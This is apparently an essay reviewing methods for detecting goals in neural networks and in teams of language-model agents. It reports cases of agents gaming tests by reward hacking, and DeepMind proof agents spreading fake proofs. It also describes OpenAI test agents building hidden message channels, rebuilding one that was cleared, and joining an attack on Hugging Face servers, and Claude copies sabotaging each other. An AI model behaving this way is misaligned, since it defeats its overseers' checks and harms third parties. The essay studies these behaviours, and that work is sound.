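A high Φ would still not identify a goal. If someone swapped the wires to the creature's two motors, it would move right whenever it would have moved left. It would become much worse at catching the correct blocks, but the Φ of A, B and C in the state that Albantakis and colleagues analysed would stay at 0.213.

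### Synergy in the middle layers

Synergy measures scale better because an analyst can apply them to pairs of components. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, did this for models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used attention heads as the components, or experts in the DeepSeek model, and one token as the time step.

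The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and recorded 100 tokens of each response. At every token they reduced each head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single number for its overall size. For each pair of heads they then estimated persistent synergy, which is information that only the two heads together carry, both at one token and at the next, and persistent redundancy, which is information that each head carries at both tokens. Finally, they averaged each measure over all the pairs containing a given head, ranked the heads on both measures, and subtracted one rank from the other.

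Attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in the early and late layers ranked as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. Neuroscientists had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, where synergy is highest in regions associated with complex thought and redundancy is highest in sensory and motor regions.

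The researchers then switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on a set of maths problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

They also trained half the heads of a small maths model at a time, and did five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by 5.0). When the model learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

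These experiments show that the ranking picks out important heads, but they are weaker evidence that synergy makes those heads important. The middle layers might matter more for some other reason, and the most synergistic heads are concentrated there, while a random selection is spread over the whole network. A better control would choose heads without regard to synergy but remove the same number from the same layers.

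The ranking is also relative, so a head with 0.1 bits of synergy and 0.5 bits of redundancy can rank as highly synergistic if the other heads have less synergy and more redundancy. The pattern therefore does not show that the middle layers carry more synergy than redundancy.

The choice of redundancy function creates a further problem. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used Williams and Beer's I_min, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using MMI. With either function, two independent bits that never change have 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Two heads whose activity drifts slowly and independently could therefore rank near the top without interacting. Pairing one head's activity on one prompt with another head's on a different prompt would show how much of the score arises this way.

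Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a head's output leaves out most of its content. If a head wrote the exact opposite of its usual output, the size would be the same. Riedl and Rosas add that the analysis covers only synergy between pairs of heads. The ranking also falls short of their own standard for emergence, because it concerns the heads' future activity rather than the task's outcome.

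The synergistic core is at most where the network combines information. Damaging it makes the model worse at maths, but this doesn't show that the model has lost a goal. The scores are also averages over all 60 prompts, so they can't show whether the core behaves differently when the model has a different goal.

### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction can test what a network computes as well as where it combines information. The analyst proposes a simple algorithm as the coarse model. The main method is the interchange intervention, which replaces a value in one run with the corresponding value from another.

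Adding two-digit numbers is a good example. One possible algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a third variable to record whether to carry a one. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, but set the carry to its value for 18 + 11, which doesn't. The answer changes from 91 to 81.
2. Run the network on 18 + 11 and save its activity at the place where the analyst thinks it stores the carry.
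3. Run the network on 27 + 64, replace the activity at that place with the saved values, and let the run continue.
4. Check whether the network now answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions in which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. According to Geiger and colleagues, many other methods for studying networks, including switching off components and steering a model by changing its activity, are special cases of causal abstraction.

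A variable like the carry is often spread across many neurons, so researchers usually use training to locate it. In distributed alignment search, a training procedure rotates the network's activity into new coordinates and adjusts the rotation until swapping a few of those coordinates has the predicted effect. The network's own weights stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method and concludes that Llama handles cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

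Passing the test doesn't single out a level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so the most detailed description always passes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under matching interventions may not show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. To locate the variables, the analyst needs an alignment that assigns each one its own part of the network.

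### When almost any algorithm fits

The alignment itself can also perform the computation attributed to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the alignment can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The main assumption is that each input produces a different internal state. A flexible enough alignment can then act like a lookup table, identifying the inputs and moving the network to whatever state gives the required answer.

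One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible alignment, Pythia models with random weights scored 100% for matching this algorithm, although they could not do the task. Linear alignments came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

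The theorem guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In another experiment, one proposed algorithm scored only about 50% even with a flexible alignment, apparently because the alignment was still not flexible enough. But the results for random networks show that a high score, even on new examples, is not enough to establish that a network implements an algorithm. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple alignments, but this assumes that networks store information in simple ways, and some evidence suggests that they don't always do so.

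Simple alignments can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear alignment can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output.

A small example shows how a choice of coordinates can make a network seem to use gender to choose a verb when it doesn't. Suppose g is −1 for a sentence about a man and +1 for a sentence about a woman, and the network never uses g to choose a verb. Suppose n records grammatical number, and the network chooses a plural verb whenever n is above 0. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. The network can also be described in new coordinates, p = g and q = n − g. For the man, p is −1 and q is 0. Replacing p with the woman's value of +1 and leaving q alone gives n = q + p = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Swapping the "gender" coordinate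 changes the verb only because, in the new coordinates, changing p while holding q fixed also changes n.

Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained an alignment that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule no English speaker follows. In Llama 3.1 8B, they aligned a direction with the carry in two-digit addition. Searches using only rotations had failed to find the carry in this model, but allowing a rotation plus some stretching in two dimensions was enough.

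They then checked whether the model uses these two dimensions when it adds. It normally gets 99.1% of the sums right. With the two dimensions removed, it got 98.8% right, about the same as with two random dimensions removed. This is strong evidence that the supposed carry plays little role in normal addition, though not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The geometry also supports this conclusion. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for subject-verb agreement the two directions could line up.

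An analyst who reports a high score should also show what happens when the proposed variable is removed, and what the same method finds in a network with random weights. Even then, the result only describes how the network computes an answer. Finding that a network carries digits when it adds, for example, identifies a real step in its algorithm but doesn't show that the network has a goal.

The method could be used to look for a goal if the proposed algorithm contained one. Suppose a model steers through mazes to a red or a blue door, as instructed. The algorithm would have a variable for the target and choose the best move towards it. After the analyst replaces "red" with "blue" inside the network, the model should head for the blue door. If the blue door is always on the left, a parasite feature could pass this test by combining a direction that registers the colour with one that makes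 the model turn left. It would fail in mazes where reaching the blue door means turning right. Varying the layout, like James's wall, distinguishes a goal from any one way of reaching it.

### Which level of a language model?

Most of this work concerns components. Researchers have measured the synergy of attention heads and tested causal abstractions of small groups of directions, but they were looking for places where information comes together or for steps in a calculation, not for agents. Marks and colleagues suggest that a routing mechanism has its own goal, such as keeping users engaged, but this remains a hypothesis. An analyst could test it by first looking for a variable that determines which character the model plays, then checking whether the model switches characters when a different one would keep the user more engaged. The second step is essential because a router that always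 picks the same character for the same prompt could pass the first.

Xu and Rivera came closest to testing a whole network for goals directly, with their classifier of Llama-2 7B's activity. They also tried it on models trained by scoring ten tokens in each text, and it placed these between the models trained by scoring one token and those trained by scoring every token. The trace that training leaves therefore seems to vary by degree, but its connection with goals still depends on their loose analogy.

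The character a model presents is harder to isolate, because the same weights produce many characters. Behavioural tests can help if the analyst compares characters. Suppose a model plays a bookseller and a librarian equally often, and in each role repeatedly recommends one of two books, only one of which earns a commission. The table gives the MEG score for the goal of earning commissions.

| Commission book chosen by | Bookseller | Librarian | Both, with the role not recorded |
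|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: how often | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Case 1: MEG (bits) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Case 2: how often | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Case 2: MEG (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the first case, all the evidence for the goal comes from the bookseller, and an analyst who ignored the roles would see only weak evidence of it. In the second, both characters share whatever favours the commission. It could be a goal of the whole network, a component that affects every character, or a habit left over from training. The analyst cannot tell these apart from behaviour alone and would have to intervene inside the network.

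The largest candidate for the agent is the model together with its memory and tools. Arghal and colleagues tested a model acting in an environment, where it steered through grids and collected useless keys, but they did not compare the model alone with the model plus a lasting memory.

Such a comparison should be fairly easy, because an agent's memory is often a text file. An analyst could run two copies with identical weights and instructions until they are working on different projects, then swap their files. This is an interchange intervention on the whole system, and it needs no learned alignment. If each copy takes up the other's project, and finds another way to continue when the analyst blocks the obvious one, then the memory determines which goal the system pursues. The file could not pursue a goal by itself, so the system that has the goal would have to include both the file and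 the model that reads it.

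## What the tools find in systems of several models

In one way, a team of models is easier to study than the inside of a network. Its parts are already separate, so an analyst doesn't have to search for them and can record the messages and files through which they influence each other. The analyst can also remove a member, replace it with another model, or change its instructions, then run the team again. Grinbaum (2026) points out in *The Hermon Moment* that human societies rarely leave nearly as complete a record of how their members came to act together.

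Many of the tools also need a transition matrix, which is hard to estimate for a language model because its next step can depend on everything in its conversation so far. Even a crude description of a team has too many states to estimate the matrix from one run. If each of ten members can only guess high or low, the team has 1,024 joint states, but a game of 20 rounds provides only 19 transitions between them. Repeating the run gives more data but can be expensive. A hundred repetitions of Carlini's compiler project would cost nearly $2 million.

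Copies of one model also tend to act alike whether or not they communicate, because they share training. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this can make their failures correlated. If something in a shared workspace misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the others. An analyst who sees ten copies change course together should therefore check whether they still do so when they cannot exchange messages.

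### Ten players and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a short game that is easy to repeat. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the copies are told only whether the total was too high or too low. They are not shown each other's guesses or told how many others are playing.

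Identical players usually get stuck. Suppose ten players' guesses must add up to 237, and everyone guesses the midpoint of the range that still seems possible. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 21, 23 and 24, which gives totals of 250, 120, 180, 210, 230 and 240. A guess of 23 is too low and 24 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. The group can reach 237 if seven players guess 24 and three guess 23, but to do this they must respond differently to the same feedback.

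Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained an explanation of the game and a recommendation to guess the midpoint. The persona prompt added a character for each player, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The think-about-others prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other players might guess and to complement it.

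To compare the groups, Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, and how far the total was from the target. These were the main measures:

- The emergence score, Ψ, with the group's error as the macro feature.
- Pairwise synergy between players' present and next guesses, taken as the median over all pairs.
- Stability, which is how much the guesses of three players reveal about the group's next error, as a share of the uncertainty about that error. Riedl took the median over all 120 groups of three.

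To set a baseline for each measure, Riedl removed steady trends from the data, cut each game into blocks of two rounds, shuffled the blocks, and subtracted the typical result for the shuffled games. In other checks, Riedl swapped guesses between players within a round, which destroys any lasting roles, or compared the groups with simulated players that always follow the midpoint rule.

The p-values in the table are the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work.

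| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence score above baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Stability above baseline | p = 0.976 | p = 0.858 | p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Groups under each of the three prompts showed synergy over time, but only those prompted to think about the other players showed stable coordination. Players in these groups also differed from each other most consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of models into an integrated, goal-directed group.

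Not all the measures support this conclusion. Synergy was weakest in the groups that coordinated best. In those groups, adding a third player's guess to those of the best pair barely improved prediction of the group's next error, so the coordination was largely redundant. This is consistent with the general point, also made by Riedl and Rosas, that perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. A high synergy score is therefore a poor sign that a group of models is working as a unit.

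The results also depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed steady trends, pairwise synergy was significant with the plain and persona prompts but not with the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.991). When he used the simulated midpoint players as the baseline, it was significant only with the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.025).

A positive emergence score doesn't require the players to take each other into account. Suppose eleven players guess either high or low, and each has a 60% chance of guessing the opposite of the last majority's choice, independently of the others. The majority's choice then carries 0.194 bits of information about the next majority's choice. Measured separately, the eleven guesses carry a total of 0.177 bits about it, so the score is 0.017. This is smaller than the median score in Riedl's groups, so independent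 reactions to the feedback may explain only part of the result.

The stability measure has a different weakness. A group that always alternates between too high and too low is perfectly predictable, but its stability above baseline is zero, because its blocks of two rounds are all the same and shuffling them changes nothing. Riedl describes the plain and persona groups as chaotic, but some of them may have been failing in a regular way.

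Stable coordination did not clearly help the groups win, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and adding the instruction to think about others raised the success rate in only one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, from 59% to 61%. In Qwen3 the rate fell from 71% to 58%. Qwen3 often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example because it did not account for the other players changing their guesses.

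Riedl did find a link between information and success within groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but each was more positively associated with success when the other was high (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). He measured both over the first ten rounds, so that struggling groups would not score higher just by playing longer, and corrected for the 23% of groups that finished sooner. The link is still a correlation, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy. In a further analysis, the evidence that the think-about-others prompt improves performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

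The experiment therefore provides much more evidence of a coordinated group than of a collective agent. Riedl gave every player the goal of matching the number, so the players' individual goals already explain why the group pursues it. To test the coordination further, an analyst could take two groups with the same target, exchange a player who usually guesses high for one who usually guesses low, and see whether the others take over the missing role. To show that the group itself has a goal, the analyst would also have to change what the group gains from its choices.

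### Cheating that spreads

Groups can also develop behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited.

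When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

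Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the network had adopted a goal of passing tests at any cost. The details fit a simpler explanation, in which agents copy what they see and treat acceptance as permission:

- Cheating followed the links. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.
- Teammates were hardly necessary. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.
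- Permission had an effect even without an example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.
- The habit didn't last in the networks. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rules.

The last result is the hardest to reconcile with a group-level goal, because a network with the goal of passing tests would presumably keep that goal on the next problem. Cheating carried over within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase therefore stayed within one agent's conversation and did not pass to the team.

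Vaid's experiments cannot fully separate copying from permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code was the same, so permission matters. But an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents who then saw them still cheated, so a working example also has its own effect. Both explanations are at the level of the individual member. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

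A group can have a goal even if we can explain how its behaviour spreads, just as a person can have goals even if we can explain how their neurons fire. But the claim that the group has a goal must predict something that copying alone does not. For example, it might predict that if someone blocked one way of cheating, the members would divide up the search for another.

A similar case at Google DeepMind shows that a group can be divided even when its output looks uniform. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a false method of proof spread through a shared library used by agents working on mathematical proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately before the cheating helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents resisted by checking the fake proofs, warning others or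 filing complaints, but they failed because they had no tools for enforcing the rules. The group's output looked like the work of a single agent intent on cheating, although more agents opposed the cheating than took part in it.

### Aims that nobody assigned

The strongest candidate so far for a group-level goal arose by accident in 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it intended to work separately. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

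Grinbaum argues that the agents' messages created a social order that then acted on the agents. They developed conventions for claiming resources and for asking others to stop, and some became coordinators that assigned work. Projects passed from one agent to the next, so they outlasted the agents that started them. Some agents risked ending their own runs to gather information useful to others, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective."

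This goes beyond what Riedl and Vaid observed, because an agent that cares only about its own test has no reason to sacrifice its run. But Grinbaum does not claim that the group met the usual philosophical conditions for group agency. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, nobody could hold it responsible as a body, and its most visible coordinator was not the main coordinator of the attack.

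Training may explain the sacrifices even if the agents had no group goal. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to assist a coordinating model made these agents more willing to defer to others. An agent with this habit might obey any message that looks like an assignment. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could send an assignment that looks just as official but would damage the group's project. An agent committed to the project would refuse the harmful assignment, which a merely obedient agent would carry out.

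The group's aim was not entirely new either. Anderson notes that the agents kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their own tests, which each of them could already have wanted. OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This resembles Romeo finding another way around the wall, but agents facing the same tests might also have rediscovered the channel one by one.

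Reading the messages is not enough to settle such questions. There are too many of them, and METR's team left much of the analysis to AI systems. Grinbaum says some of these systems were too sympathetic to the agents they were studying. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

A group of models can also pursue a goal that none of them was told about, when the goal comes from a person outside the group. Anderson describes hackers who used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of Claude. No copy needed to be told the purpose. If the analyst leaves the hackers out of the system, their goal can look like the group's own.

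Models with the same weights can have different goals. In an experiment at Anthropic, copies of Claude shared a codebase, but each was told to convert it to a different programming language. The copies tried to shut each other down and sabotaged each other's work. Treating the group as one agent would have led to very poor predictions of its behavior.

### A test for a team

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their theory of collective agency could apply to teams of language models, but they leave the experiment to others. It could follow their voting simulation, in which they changed the incentives, predicted the response with a simpler model, and measured the error. For a team of language models, one can compare the error of a model that treats the team as one agent with the error of a model that treats it as many.

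Suppose ten copies of a model each have an hour to spend. A copy that works on its own feature earns 1 point for itself. A copy that works on the team's shared tests earns b points, which the team divides equally, so that copy receives b/10. A single agent that wants the highest total would put every copy on the shared tests whenever b is above 1, while ten agents that each want the highest score for themselves would choose the shared tests only when b is above 10.

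| Value of an hour on shared tests (b) | Copies on shared tests, one-agent model | Copies on shared tests, many-agent model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |

The models make different predictions only in the middle row. If eight copies work on the shared tests when b is 3, the one-agent model is wrong by two copies and the many-agent model by eight.

The procedure would be as follows:

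1. Check that a single copy responds to points when it works alone. If it ignores them, the team's choices reveal nothing about either model.
2. Run the team many times with different values of b, changing which copy has which task.
3. Use some of these runs to estimate how reliably the copies choose the better option. Jørgensen and colleagues' framework allows for agents that are only roughly rational.
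4. Predict the remaining runs with both models, and also with a model in which each copy repeats what most of its teammates did last time. Vaid's results show why the copying model is needed.
5. Repeat the experiment without messages between the copies.

Even if the one-agent model succeeds, each copy might separately want the highest team total. A task with two stable outcomes can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the team earns 10 points if everyone uses an old file format, 20 if everyone uses a new one, and nothing if they mix the two. Copies that share a goal could keep using the old format, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' two-agent example. If the team switches to the new format only when its members can exchange messages, then the messages are part of what makes it act as one agent.

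The analyst also has to treat a change in the points as a change in the rules of the game, even though each copy reads about the change in its prompt. If the change counted as an ordinary input, Proposition 16 would rule out a non-trivial agent before the test began.

### Members, teams and people

Designers often decide in advance whether to evaluate a team or its members. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a principle for choosing. If a planner, a programmer and a reviewer exist only to produce one piece of software, the paper treats the whole system as the smallest unit of independent action. Traders in a market are separate units, even if they all want the same thing, because each can pursue its own profit at the expense of the others or of the market.

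The principle is sensible, but a job description does not show what a model will do. A reviewer might keep rejecting good code because its instructions reward finding faults, even when this stops the team from finishing. The incentive test would reveal such a conflict, whereas Lee and colleagues assume in their classification that there is none.

Meertens and colleagues would leave the scale open at the start. They compare the problem to the old metaphysical question of when several things make up one larger thing, and argue that evaluators need not answer that question first. They also describe a warehouse experiment in which a swarm of robots was not most efficient when each robot had the most detailed information about both the boxes and its own faults. An evaluator who rated the robots one at a time might have expected the best-informed robots to form the best swarm.

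There are good safety reasons to test both the group and its members. Anderson argues that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. For example, agents that each accept correction may resist it as a group. Vaid's experiments show that testing a member alone can mislead even about that member, since the same model behaved very differently after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Testing at both levels could matter even more in future. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, roughly described as ability beyond that of large human organisations. A collective could have such ability even if none of its members did.

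Mixed teams of people and models raise the same issues. Aviation researchers already describe a crew's awareness of its situation as spread across its members, without suggesting that the crew has a mind. For teams that include AI, Riedl and Rosas object that most studies compare only a person working alone with the same person using AI, which can show a gain but not where it comes from.

Suppose a person alone can answer 50 of 100 questions and an AI alone can answer 60, with 30 in common. Between them they can answer 80. If the pair gets 80 right, it may have just picked the better answer each time. If it gets 90 right, it has answered at least ten questions that neither could answer alone. But the person might have improved just by trying again, so a fair comparison would also give the person a second attempt without the AI.

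These comparisons concern what a mixed team can do. To find out whose goal the team pursues, an experimenter could replace the person halfway through a project with someone who wants a different result. If the models change direction at once, the goal came from the person. If they keep working towards the old result against the new person's wishes, the models or their shared files contain a goal that doesn't depend on the person.
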